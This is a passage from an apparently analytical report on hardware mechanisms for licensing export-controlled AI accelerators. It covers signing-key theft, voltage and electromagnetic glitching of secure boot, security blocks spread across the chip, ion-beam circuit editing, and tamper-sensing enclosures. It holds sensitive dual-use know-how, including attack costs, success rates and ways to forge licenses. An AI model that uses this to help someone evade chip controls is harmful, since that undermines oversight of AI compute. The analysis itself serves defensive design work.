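A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could write any firmware and the chip would accept it as the manufacturer's. Petrie mentions that an attacker might also persuade an employee to sign a modified version or hide a backdoor in an official one. Revoking a stolen key offers limited protection against an owner who has it, because revocation usually requires delivering new information to the chip, and the owner controls what gets delivered.

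Manufacturers have lost such keys before. In 2010 hackers worked out the private key that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, because Sony had reused a number that has to be different for every signature. In 2023 extortionists published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, including private keys for signing the firmware of dozens of its products. A group called Lapsus$ breached Nvidia in February 2022 and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows drivers. Those certificates did not sign the firmware that a GPU checks at start-up, so they would not have defeated a license scheme. But a key that unlocked every export-controlled accelerator would be a more valuable target than the gaming hardware and trade secrets at stake in that breach, and it would attract foreign intelligence services.

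Petrie would protect the licenses by requiring signatures from several regulators. A chipmaker could similarly split its firmware key so that no single employee or office could sign a release. That would make the key harder to steal without changing chips already sold. It would not help if the chipmaker's own government ordered it to sign something, and a rival state relying on the licenses would have to consider that risk.

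### Faults in the start-up check

The owner can also attack the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage during secure boot. After the processor works out whether a signature is valid, it executes an instruction that accepts or rejects the firmware. A well-timed disturbance can make it skip that instruction. Engineers call this fault injection, or glitching, and smartcard makers were already defending against it around 2000.

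Two studies showed that voltage glitching had become cheap even against much more complex chips. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip for cars and other embedded computers. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes an attack on AMD's server processors, in which a small security core called the Secure Processor verifies firmware and protects cloud customers' keys.

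Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on a current phone chip that used electromagnetic pulses instead of voltage changes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains a voltage attack that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented in 2026 on Microsoft's original Xbox One.

| Target | Equipment | Effort and reliability | What the attackers gained |
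|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tegra X2, introduced in 2016 (Bittner and colleagues) | Cheap, readily available parts | About 8 hours of searching for a first success, then under 10 seconds each time | Full control of the boot processor, its hidden start-up code and decryption keys |
| AMD Secure Processor, three generations of server chips (Buhren and Krachenfels) | About $42 | Up to 6 hours for a first success, then 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average | Their own firmware on the security core, and keys that sign attestation reports |
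| MediaTek Dimensity 7300 phone chip, 4-nanometer process (Ledger) | Electromagnetic tools with open-source designs | 0.1 to 1 percent of attempts succeed, at about one attempt per second | Their own code at the highest privilege level |
| Microsoft Xbox One, released in 2013 (Semiconductor Engineering) | Voltage-fault equipment and specially developed instruments | Roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts while searching for the right timing | Unsigned code at every level of the console |

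The researchers reported the AMD waiting times as averages, but their success rates, at about one attempt every three seconds, imply a narrower range of about 27 to 41 minutes. An attacker can tolerate a very low success rate if a computer makes the attempts. For example, if one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and each took a minute, he would wait about 17 hours on average, which is a minor delay for a chip that may then run for months.

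An attack takes much more than equipment, though. The Ledger team, which specializes in this work, needed about three months to get from its first experiments to full control. Gaasedelen had to develop new instruments because he could not see what was happening inside the console, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Most of this effort goes into finding an attack for the first time, and later attackers can start from the published result.

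The attack in the AMD study comes closest to what an owner trying to evade licensing would want. AMD's security core normally accepts firmware only if AMD's public key verifies the signature. The researchers substituted their own key, and the fault made the core accept it, so the core then treated firmware they had signed as genuine. A similar successful attack on an accelerator would let its owner run firmware that has no license check, or that checks licenses against his own key instead of the authorizer's.

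They also extracted secrets that AMD uses to derive attestation keys, which let them compute a valid key for any firmware version. A machine's owner could therefore run an old release and send a correctly signed report naming a new one. This would undermine Petrie's plan to use attestation to confirm that owners have updated their chips and used up their old licenses. A fault in the boot process could both defeat the license check and falsify the evidence that the check was working.

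Bittner and colleagues avoided the Tegra X2's signature check by using a hidden start-up program that Nvidia used for testing, which accepted unsigned code. Nvidia had disabled this program with fuses before selling the chips, but the researchers induced a fault that made the processor behave as if the fuses permitted it. Protecting only the signature check would not have prevented this attack, so anyone assessing a firmware license would need to know about every test and repair mode that the manufacturer had left in the chip.

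### From one chip to thousands

Glitching is less dangerous than a flaw that an owner can exploit by software alone, because a glitch normally lasts only until the next restart and somebody has to connect equipment to each chip to be unlocked. Repeating the glitch is still practical, however. Bittner and colleagues note that an attacker could fit a small implant that produces the fault automatically whenever the device starts, as a group called Team Xecuter did for the Nintendo Switch games console. The work on each chip, and the cost across a data center, depend heavily on how the accelerator is packaged and powered.

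Glitching one chip can also reveal a software flaw that attackers can exploit on every chip of the same model. Bittner and colleagues describe how researchers glitched the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Switch, to read start-up code that the chip was supposed to keep hidden. In that code, the researchers found a bug that let them run unsigned programs. The start-up code is part of the silicon, so neither Nintendo nor Nvidia could correct it on consoles already sold. Owners who knew about the bug could exploit it without glitching their own chips.

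An owner with thousands of accelerators could do the same, but might not find a bug, since a short, carefully reviewed program may not contain one. Keeping the start-up code secret makes it harder to attack, but also harder for outsiders to review. Petrie hopes that physical attacks would be difficult to apply reliably to thousands of chips, which is reasonable only if the attacks don't uncover something that software can reuse on other chips.

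### What the newer results say about accelerators

None of the four targets is a data center accelerator, and their protections vary. After reproducing the Tegra X2 attack, Nvidia told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The company has also patented a circuit in which one part of a chip monitors the voltage of another and signals if it drops. Software can help by repeating important checks and by storing "yes" and "no" as values so different that a small error can't turn one into the other. Bittner and colleagues recommend combining hardware and software countermeasures because neither can remove the risk completely. For example, a monitor may miss a disturbance with an unusual shape, and electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without going through the power supply.

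Ledger's result shows that an advanced manufacturing process does not protect a chip by itself. The target was made on a 4-nanometer process, and the team did not have to alter the circuit board. MediaTek replied that electromagnetic attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip and that it had not specifically hardened this one against them. Ledger sells hardware wallets that rely on specially hardened chips, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones are weak, but the experiment does support that conclusion about ordinary chips. An accelerator without good fault detection might also fail within minutes, while one that has it might last longer.

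The Xbox One is more encouraging for defenders. Microsoft designed the console to stop customers from running unsigned software, which is close to the problem of enforcing a license on an AI chip. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) notes that attempts to break it had failed for over a decade, and that the new attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use. Twelve years is far longer than an accelerator stays useful for frontier work, and many regulators would be satisfied with a firmware license that lasted half as long.

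But attackers gain little from breaking into an old games console beyond prestige and some pirated games. A government cut off from new AI chips could have a well-funded laboratory break the protections on an AI chip, and the laboratory would not publish the result. Microsoft could not patch the weakness used in the Xbox One attack, because it is in the start-up code in the silicon. If an accelerator had a similar weakness, the only complete remedy could also be a new chip.

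### Two commercial precedents

Ansari notes that RAND cited Intel On Demand, which licensed extra processor features, as a commercially viable program similar to RAND's own scheme for slowing down unlicensed GPUs. But a company that declined to pay Intel still had a working processor, so the program is weak evidence about an owner whose chips stop completely and who has no legal way to restart them.

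Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a better test, because many owners had an immediate financial reason to defeat it. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company hoped to keep the cards available for gamers, and sold separate products to miners. It said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

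Within weeks, in March, Nvidia released a driver for developers that accidentally included internal code disabling the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Because the driver was a genuine Nvidia product, miners did not have to forge a signature or modify a card. Petrie warns about this kind of flawed signed release, and Nvidia made the mistake even though it was trying to protect its own product plans.

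Nvidia put the limit on other gaming cards later that year. The makers of mining software found ways around the detection that recovered part of the lost speed at first and all of it by May 2022. An AI license would not directly share this weakness. The mining limit had to distinguish one type of calculation from another, so programmers could try to disguise mining as something else. Petrie's license counts every clock cycle, whatever the chip is calculating, and he gave this as a reason to think his update would be easier to build than the mining limit.

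However, a similar accidental release could happen with any firmware license. Nvidia responded by making RTX 3060 cards shipped from May 2021 require a newer driver with a revised limit. Owners of earlier cards could keep mining at full speed with the old driver.

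## License checks built into thousands of places on the chip

A firmware license fails once the owner gets a single altered program to run. Petrie's 2025 design tries to remove that weak point by building the license check into the chip's circuitry thousands of times. Each copy, called a security block, is a small circuit that checks its own licenses and controls one function the chip needs to work. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once, because an owner who gets past 9,999 blocks is still stopped by one that remains locked.

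Petrie reports no layout, simulation or test chip for this design, and no group appears to have announced a prototype since. Engineers have built the main components separately, so the doubts are mostly about how thousands of blocks would behave together in a commercial accelerator with a hostile owner.

### What a block contains

Each block has its own random-number source, signature check and allowance. A small controller elsewhere on the chip collects the blocks' nonces for the owner to send to the authorizer, then delivers each license to the right block. Nobody has to trust this controller, because if it garbles a license or delivers it to the wrong block, the signature check fails and the block stays locked. Petrie suggests that the microcontrollers already on Nvidia's chips could serve as this controller.

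A block can control a very simple function. In Petrie's smallest example, the block is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks could add numbers. A switch is probably the better choice, because a program may tolerate some wrong sums but will usually stall if a packet never arrives.

Most of a block's circuitry would go into checking signatures. Petrie uses the common signature method ECDSA and cites a compact circuit from smartcard research that needs fewer than 9,000 gates, the circuits that each perform one logical operation. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. A circuit this small is slow because it reuses the same few parts for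 many steps, but that hardly matters if a block checks only one or two licenses a day.

The blocks therefore take up little silicon, though adding them may take considerable design effort. Signals have to get through each stage of a chip within a clock cycle, so Petrie would put the blocks where there is time to spare. He concedes that fitting in thousands of them could complicate the physical design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that when the same chip both runs the AI and enforces the rules on its use, tightening the security can mean delaying or changing the whole product, which a chipmaker has good commercial reason to resist.

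### Nothing to steal, but not much room

The only key in Petrie's main type of block is the authorizer's public key, so an owner who dissolves the packaging and photographs every layer finds nothing that helps him forge a license. To stop him from replacing the public key with his own, Petrie puts it in mask ROM, a memory whose contents depend on the chip's wiring, so changing the key would mean physically altering each block. This also prevents the authorizer from changing it. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a thief steals a private key. Each new key needs at least one new photomask, the expensive stencil that prints a layer of the circuit, so an authorizer would probably settle for a few large batches.

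Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against leakage and faults takes up considerable space, and the budget looks tight once designers add it. The signature circuit alone uses 36,000 transistors. An ordinary register needs roughly 24 transistors per bit, so holding a 128-bit nonce could take about 3,000 of the remaining 4,000. That leaves very little for the allowance counter and the function the block controls, let alone a circuit to detect voltage glitches.

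But Ansari's objection applies more to some protections than to others. Engineers disguise a circuit's power use and timing so that an attacker can't infer a secret key from them. A block that only verifies signatures has no secret key to leak, although its power use might still help an attacker time a glitch. Every type of block does need protection against faults. The chip has room for it, since blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors. The objection therefore counts against the published budget much more than against the idea.

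### When redundancy helps the defender

Suppose that an attack works on any given block 99.9 percent of the time, and that success or failure on one block does not affect the others. The chance that it works on all 10,000 blocks of a chip is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, so the owner would unlock only about one chip in 22,000.

This result depends heavily on the exact success rate and on whether the chip is useless with a few blocks still locked. Petrie is inconsistent about the second point, writing in one place that an attacker must get past every block and in another that the attacker must disable the majority. The table shows how much this matters, using illustrative figures that assume 10,000 independent blocks.

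| Success rate per block | Chips unlocked if every block must fall | Chips usable if 20 locked blocks do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Effectively none | Effectively none |
| 99.9% | 0.0045% | 99.8% |
| 99.99% | 37% | Nearly all |
| 99.999% | 90% | Nearly all |

An attack that has a 99.9 percent chance of unlocking each of 10,000 blocks would almost never unlock them all, but it would almost always succeed if the accelerator could work around just 20 locked blocks. Accelerators already work around broken parts. The full H100 design has 144 processor clusters, but Nvidia sells the chip with at most 132 switched on so that it can use chips with a few defects. If designers spread the 10,000 blocks evenly over the clusters, each cluster would have about 69. The same attack would unlock all 69 blocks in about 93 percent of clusters, leaving about 134 working clusters per chip, slightly more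 than the 132 Nvidia switches on. The owner would still need a way to steer work around the locked clusters, but the position of the blocks matters more than their number. Many of them have to control parts with no spare, such as the paths that every cluster uses to reach memory.

An owner might also rewrite his software to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control each path for calculations or data. The auditors would also have to consider slow or clumsy paths that programmers would normally avoid, because an owner with no licenses might accept a large loss of speed.

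The independence calculation also assumes that the owner gets one try at each block, but an owner who glitches the chip can try repeatedly. Suppose a voltage disturbance reaches the whole chip and has a 1 percent chance of unlocking each block, and that unlocked blocks stay unlocked. Unlocking a single block would take 100 attempts on average. Unlocking all 10,000 would take about 1,000, only ten times as many, because each disturbance acts on all the locked blocks at once.

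Failed attempts have to leave the owner worse off. In Petrie's proposal, glitch detectors inside the blocks cancel the allowance when they sense a disturbance, so that trying to open the remaining blocks would lock many of those already open. He would also vary the timing of the checks from block to block, which makes one disturbance less likely to catch many blocks at the right moment. Without the detectors, though, the owner could keep trying, so the design depends on them. They are among the parts that Ansari thinks will not fit.

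Redundancy also makes an honest owner's chips more likely to stall. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting a valid license, 1 percent of chips would stall at each renewal, or about 1,000 in a data center with 100,000 chips. Manufacturing defects are another problem. A chipmaker that finds a dead security block in a new chip will want to bypass it and sell the chip, but attackers would look for any built-in bypass.

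### What all the blocks share

Ten thousand copies of one circuit contain the same design mistakes. If there is a 1 percent chance that the circuit has a flaw that opens every copy, the owner's chance of unlocking the chip is at least 1 percent, about 200 times what it would be if the copies failed independently. Adding another 10,000 copies would not lower that minimum.

The flaw could be in the logic, such as a counter that jumps to its maximum when it should stop at zero. It could also come from the test circuits that chipmakers include to find manufacturing defects, which can read and set registers all over a chip. If those circuits could reach the allowance counters, an owner who reactivated the circuits might fill every counter at once. Petrie does not discuss test circuits, but researchers broke the Tegra X2 through a test mode that Nvidia had disabled. Finding such flaws takes outside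 experts with access to the design. Security academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products.

Someone may also insert the flaw deliberately. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would affect an entire production run. Petrie proposes auditing the finished design, then taking apart a random sample of chips to check that they match it.

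The blocks also all depend on the same signature method. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key, and a government might know of some other weakness that it has not published. The attacker would need to do the calculation only once for all the chips that use that key. Stealing the authorizer's private key would have the same result. In either case, the blocks would accept forged licenses even if they worked as designed.

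Finally, all the blocks draw power from the same supply, which the owner controls. The blocks usually get their nonces from ring oscillators, loops of gates whose switching times vary slightly and unpredictably. Voltage and temperature affect every oscillator on the chip, so an owner who found conditions that made one predictable might be able to use them to make all of them predictable. Petrie's suggestion of combining several sources of randomness helps only if the same conditions don't make every source predictable.

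### Editing the circuit

An owner with a good laboratory could try to rewire the blocks. The standard tool is a focused ion beam, which fires charged atoms at a tiny spot to cut wires and, with suitable gases, can also deposit new material. Chipmakers use it to test a correction on a few chips before paying for new photomasks. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (Livengood, Tan and colleagues, 2011) describes how Intel demonstrated its 486 processor to an audience in April 1989 with a handful of chips, none of which would have worked without such an edit.

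Petrie argues that editing AI accelerators is impractical because, below the 7-nanometer manufacturing generation, their features are too small for most common tools, such as gallium beams, to resolve. He cites *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), which concerns the 14-nanometer generation. Engineers have since edited newer chips.

Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues partly confirm the difficulty in *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*. They report that circuit editing was losing critical capability on Intel's 10-nanometer and 7-nanometer processes because the beams cut less precisely and produced poorer images to guide the operator. The team then switched from gallium to a cesium beam and, on Intel's 10-nanometer processors, made what it calls the first successful cesium edits. *Electrical characterization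 of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes an edit on a 7-nanometer chip that still used gallium, with the beam at two energies. In the accompanying electrical tests, the devices' behavior shifted only slightly.

Neon beams can be finer still, and have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nanometers for circuit editing, with damage comparable to or less than that from gallium, according to *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023). The names of manufacturing generations are labels, and the closest wires on a "7 nanometer" chip are several times farther apart than 7 nanometers, so an editor might not need cuts as narrow as the name suggests. Livengood and colleagues say that edits have historically needed holes three to four times as wide as the generation's smallest feature.

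The harder problem may be reaching the transistors. The front of a modern chip has ten or more layers of wiring, and in 2011 Livengood and colleagues already considered it virtually impossible to reach transistor signals from that side. Since 1996, engineers have been able to work through the silicon from the back, using infrared light to see where they are. EAG (2020), a laboratory company, recommends the back because of the wiring on the front. Livengood and colleagues, however, thought the back was nearly as difficult as the front on the chips of their day.

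Newer chips may block access from the back too. Some manufacturers are moving the power wiring there, which puts the transistors in the middle of the chip with metal on both sides. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* notes that this blocks the optical methods engineers use to find faults, and that more than ten front layers severely limit access for an ion beam. This would help the defender, but chipmakers have to debug their own products, so they are developing new ways to examine these chips. Kirsch, Rahman and colleagues at Intel describe one set of methods. Intel says that its designers hid errors in a test chip with power wiring on the back, and that its validation team found them. These methods read signals without rewiring anything, but they could still help an attacker, who needs to know what a circuit is doing before he can change it.

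In the published successes, engineers made a few edits on a few chips and could consult the manufacturer's layout, which an outsider would first have to reconstruct. These results don't show that anyone can edit chips in bulk. Accounts of edits at 5 nanometers or below are hard to find, though a government laboratory would have no reason to publish one. Höflich and colleagues say that making structures with ion beams on a larger scale will require higher throughput and better reproducibility. Ansari accepts that states can edit individual chips but calls editing thousands of them economically implausible.

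Redundancy also works better against editing than against glitching, because a botched edit can ruin the chip. An owner who needed 10,000 edits per chip and succeeded at 99.9 percent of them would get one working chip in 22,000, and couldn't retry the failures. Petrie would make each edit riskier by placing the security transistors right next to the ones they control. He would also give each block several allowance counters, so that one edit can't unlock it, and hide some blocks inside the stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

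Petrie's claim therefore seems sound if the owner has to alter thousands of separate places on each chip. It would fail if the layout contained one wire that enabled many blocks, such as a shared "approved" signal or a common test line. A designer could easily add such a wire for convenience, so the audit of the layout should look for one.

### Blocks that fail for different reasons

To reduce the risk of a shared flaw, Petrie proposes putting several types of block on each chip. If two types each had a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both failed would be 1 in 10,000. This works only if the essential paths pass through blocks of both types. Otherwise, an owner who defeats one type can use the paths it controls and ignore the rest. Petrie suggests blocks with other signature methods and sketches three types that each omit a component of the main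 design.

**Stored counters instead of random numbers.** It is hard to verify that a random-number generator is sound, so some blocks could build each nonce from a fixed block ID and a counter of licenses used. An authorizer can predict these nonces, so it could send licenses in advance. Each counter needs 2,000 one-time bits for five years of daily licenses, so 10,000 such blocks would need 20 million bits on every chip. Petrie would have several blocks share the high-voltage source that writes the bits, so an owner who disabled one source could stop several counters.

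**Shared secret keys instead of public ones.** Each block and the authorizer hold the same 256-bit key, which the authorizer uses to compute a code valid only for the current nonce. The method, AES-256, should withstand quantum computers much better than ECDSA. But every block now contains a secret, so disguising the block's power use becomes important. Each block should have its own key, so that an attacker who extracts one can't use it to license the others. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authorizer would have to guard about 320 gigabytes of keys. That is little data, but anyone who copied it, at the authorizer's office or the factory that wrote the keys, could issue licenses.

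Petrie gives the area of a leakage-resistant AES circuit as 20 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer process. This must be a mistake, since that area would hold only a few dozen gates and even a very compact AES circuit needs a couple of thousand. His conclusion that the blocks would take up little space is probably still correct, because a protected AES circuit should be no larger than the signature circuit in the main design.

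The last type of block uses no cryptography, so it would still work if every cipher failed. Each block holds 10,000 secret random bits, and the authorizer keeps a copy. The block's nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid license lists their values. Petrie expects these blocks to need about 100 licenses in five years. An owner who kept them all would know at most 5,000 bits, or half of the secret, so he would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new license. Petrie concludes that forging a license would take about 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, guesses, which at one guess per second is about a year.

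This estimate is too high if the block issues a fresh nonce after every wrong guess, because the owner can keep guessing until he gets a nonce that mostly requires bits he knows. For each of the 50 positions, he knows the answer half the time and guesses correctly in half of the other cases, so he is right with probability 0.75. He gets all 50 right with probability 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about once in 1.8 million tries. At one try per second, that takes about 20 days on average. Petrie's licenses for these blocks last a month, so the owner could forge them faster than he used them up.

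A hundred licenses would reveal half the secret only in the worst case. Random nonces would select some bits more than once, so the average would be only about 39 percent, and a forgery would then take about two years. But the block needs a new license after every restart, so an owner could learn half the secret by restarting his chips often enough to collect about 138 licenses.

Using more bits fixes the problem. If each license listed 100 bits from a 20,000-bit secret, an owner who knew half of them would need about 100,000 years to guess the rest at one try per second. The block would need twice as much permanent memory.

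The block could also keep the same nonce until it receives the right answer, so that the owner can't get an easier one by guessing wrong. With 25 unknown bits, he would find the answer in about six months on average. He might try restarting the chip to get an easier nonce. About one nonce in 300 has 15 or fewer unknown bits, and he could try every combination for one of those in nine hours. But each restart also locks all the other blocks and gives them new nonces. On a chip with 1,000 blocks of this type, roughly one would have 36 or more unknown bits, which would take about 1,000 years to guess. Holding the nonce therefore protects a chip well only if it has many blocks and needs all of them.

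## Enclosures that sense tampering and disable the chip

Security blocks make a chip harder to alter but leave it within reach of the owner's tools. A flexHEG keeps those tools out by sealing the accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which checks compliance.

### The guarantee processor

In one design that Petrie and Aarne propose, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. They call a component in this position an interlock. When a license runs out, the guarantee processor blocks the traffic. The accelerator can't do useful work without instructions, whatever firmware it runs, so the license check no longer depends on the accelerator's own secure boot. Blocking the traffic does no damage, and work can resume when a new license arrives.

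Because the guarantee processor can run any program, a license could cover a particular kind of job instead of the whole chip. For example, a regulator might let owners run small jobs freely and require a license only for very large training runs. To measure a run spread over many chips, each guarantee processor would attach to its outgoing data a list of the chips that contributed and how many operations each had done. The receiving processor would merge this list with its own, keeping the higher number for any chip that appears in both to avoid counting work twice. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators normally exchange.

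This flexibility requires much more software than a security block does, which creates more places for bugs. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers would do best to build the guarantee processor into the network interface controller, which connects servers to each other and which some data center operators already replace with their own version. But in Nvidia's NVL72 system, the 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data over separate links. A check in the network controller could stop racks from working together, but an owner with no license might still be able to use each rack on its own.

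If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, smugglers could also divert bare accelerators before the factory adds the restrictions. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues suggests pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that an accelerator works only with its own guarantee processor.

The enclosure would also make it easier to give the chip a trustworthy clock, because the battery and sensors that protect the guarantee processor would protect the clock too. Licenses could then expire on a set date, so an owner could no longer save unused allowance for a later crisis.

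### How the enclosure detects an intrusion

Designers can embed a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure wall and monitor its electrical properties continuously. If a drill cuts a conductor, the mesh's resistance changes. Measuring capacitance, the amount of charge that neighboring conductors store at a given voltage, can also reveal whether someone has moved the conductors or brought metal close to them. The spacing of the conductors limits how small a hole the mesh can detect.

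Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves. The waves reflect off every surface inside, and a receiver compares the resulting pattern with a stored one. Paul Staat and colleagues, who developed this "anti-tamper radio", tested it by inserting needles into server cases. Under ideal conditions it detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once the needle was 16 millimeters inside, but it was less sensitive in a running server. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes. A plastic or glass probe might disturb the waves less.

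Some attacks leave the wall intact, so the enclosure needs other sensors. Voltage sensors can detect glitching, and light sensors can detect a laser aimed at the chip. Radiation sensors can detect attempts to disturb the circuits or image them with X-rays. A temperature sensor has to trigger before the memory gets cold enough to keep its contents after the power goes off. Petrie and Aarne would also measure how fast the temperature changes. Setting the limits is difficult because an accelerator's temperature varies with its workload, and the interim report warns that the heat may affect the sensors' calibration.

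If all the sensors report to one alarm circuit, an attacker can concentrate on that circuit. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently. O'Gara and colleagues also propose having the protections check one another, so that an attacker can't study and defeat them separately. But if any sensor can trigger the response, each added sensor makes false alarms more frequent. For example, if ten sensors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the enclosure will have one about once a century.

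### Turning the wall into a key

The wall can also supply a secret key. Manufacturing gives each mesh slightly different electrical properties. A circuit inside the enclosure measures these properties at startup and calculates the key from them. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the right key, and anything encrypted with that key stays unreadable.

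This protection works even while the device has no power, since the key doesn't exist until the circuit calculates it. Vincent Immler and colleagues built an enclosure of this kind in 2018 and called it B-TREPID. They then made a cover from ordinary flexible circuit board and reported measurements from 115 samples, along with physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for security comparable to the third of four levels in FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Their results show that the method works on more than one carefully made sample, but not that it would stop an attack by a state.

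Once the device is running, an attacker could try to read the key from its circuits. Petrie and Aarne note that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a circuit that calculates the key at startup, then uses the same mesh as an active sensor and erases the key if it detects an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne would also place the sensitive wiring where nobody could reach it without first damaging the mesh.

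### When the battery runs out

Active sensors need battery power whenever the accelerator is unplugged, including in a warehouse or on a truck. Their current draw limits what they can monitor during that time. For example, a mesh that draws 10 microamps could run for about 11 years on a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery, ignoring battery aging. A radio sensor that draws 10 milliamps would drain the same battery in about four days.

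In the interim report's design, losing battery power triggers the same response as an intrusion, so an owner can't get around the sensors by waiting for the battery to run out. The response itself needs energy, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest capacitors that act while the battery still has a little charge left. They also propose a large outer battery that technicians could replace while a smaller inner one kept the sensors running. If the replacement took too long, the inner battery would trigger the response.

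An honest owner could therefore lose a chip by leaving it in storage for too long. IBM's secure coprocessors, the plug-in cards that banks use to protect keys, have a similar limitation. IBM warns in its manuals that a card becomes permanently unusable if it loses battery power. This may be acceptable for a few cards in a bank, but a company with 100,000 accelerators would have to track the battery of every spare.

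### What an alarm should do

In their 2025 overview of flexHEGs, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper detection and response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. This matters to a state that fears sabotage, because an authorizer could stop the state's chips by withholding licenses but could not destroy them with a message. By default, the response erases the secret keys, and it can optionally disable the accelerator permanently.

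The main proposals for the response are as follows.

| Response | Effect | Can be added to an existing chip design? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase keys | The chip can't sign reports or decrypt protected data | Yes, if the enclosure holds the keys | The accelerator may still run |
| Set antifuses | Many small links permanently switch off circuits across the chip | No | An ion beam might be able to repair them |
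| Voltage pulse | Capacitors overload critical circuits | Yes | The surge has to destroy parts that the owner can't replace |
| Reactive material | Intense heat destroys part of the chip | Yes, during packaging | Manufacturing and safety |

An antifuse starts as a gap in a circuit, and a high voltage turns it into a permanent connection. The interim report proposes putting thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the accelerator and designing its parts, such as the multiplication circuits, to stop working once the antifuses are set. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy. The report raises the question of whether an automated ion beam could repair the antifuses quickly. As with editing thousands of security blocks, even a small failure rate per repair would ruin most chips. But the antifuses, like the blocks, must control parts that the chip can't work without.

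Capacitors that deliver a damaging voltage pulse would be easier to add, because they require no change to the accelerator's main chip. Designers would have to test that the pulse reaches the computing circuits. If it burned out only the components near the power input, an owner with a repair workshop could replace them.

The reactive material in these proposals is nanothermite, a thin layer of very small particles that releases intense heat when an electrical pulse ignites it. Igniting it would leave little doubt that the chip no longer worked, and might also stop an attacker from studying the design. But the chips could ignite by accident in a data center, and the interim report favors methods that don't add major safety hazards. O'Gara and colleagues also list acid and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

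Any of these responses has to finish before the attacker can disconnect it. A destructive response could also help a saboteur. Even if nobody can trigger it with a message, switching off a building's cooling might set off the temperature sensors in thousands of enclosures. It would be safer to shut the accelerators down when they overheat and destroy them only when other sensors also detect an intrusion.

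### Why a chip may survive the loss of its keys

O'Gara and colleagues observe that erasing information is easier than destroying hardware, but a chip doesn't need a secret to multiply numbers. If an intrusion erases the key that signs a chip's reports, the chip can no longer prove its identity. That is a serious loss for an owner who has to satisfy inspectors, but not for one who has expelled them. The license check doesn't depend on a secret either, because the chip verifies licenses with a public key. An owner who opens the enclosure, loses every key and then bypasses the guarantee processor may still have a working accelerator.

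Erasing a key disables the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator needs to run. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's firmware. The guarantee processor would decrypt the firmware at each startup. After an intrusion, it would no longer have the key, so the owner couldn't use the accelerator.

However, every accelerator of the same model can run the same firmware. An owner who obtained one unencrypted copy could load it into every accelerator he had opened. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single employee of the chipmaker could leak it. A later firmware release would not help, because the old copy would still work on the opened accelerators. The designers would be relying on the chipmaker to keep the file secret for years, although many of its engineers need to work with it.

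The key could instead protect settings that differ from chip to chip. Manufacturers tune some circuits, such as high-speed connections, to allow for small variations in production, so a leaked copy of one chip's settings might not work on another. But an owner who obtained the factory's procedure for finding the settings could work them out for every chip.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest building part of the accelerator from reconfigurable logic, whose function depends on a stored configuration, and erasing that configuration after an intrusion. If every chip used the same configuration, an attacker could use one leaked copy to restore any erased chip. Giving each chip a different configuration would avoid this, but the manufacturer would have to generate and test all of them and protect the whole set from theft.

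IBM's coprocessors have less of this problem because their purpose is to hold keys, and a card that has lost its keys is of little use to a thief even if he gets its processor running again. An accelerator is valuable for its arithmetic, so a promise about its future use requires physically destroying the circuits or disabling them in some other way.

### Getting the heat out

Commercial secure enclosures protect devices that produce little heat. An Nvidia B200 accelerator can produce 1,200 watts of heat, all of which must escape through the enclosure's wall or openings in it.

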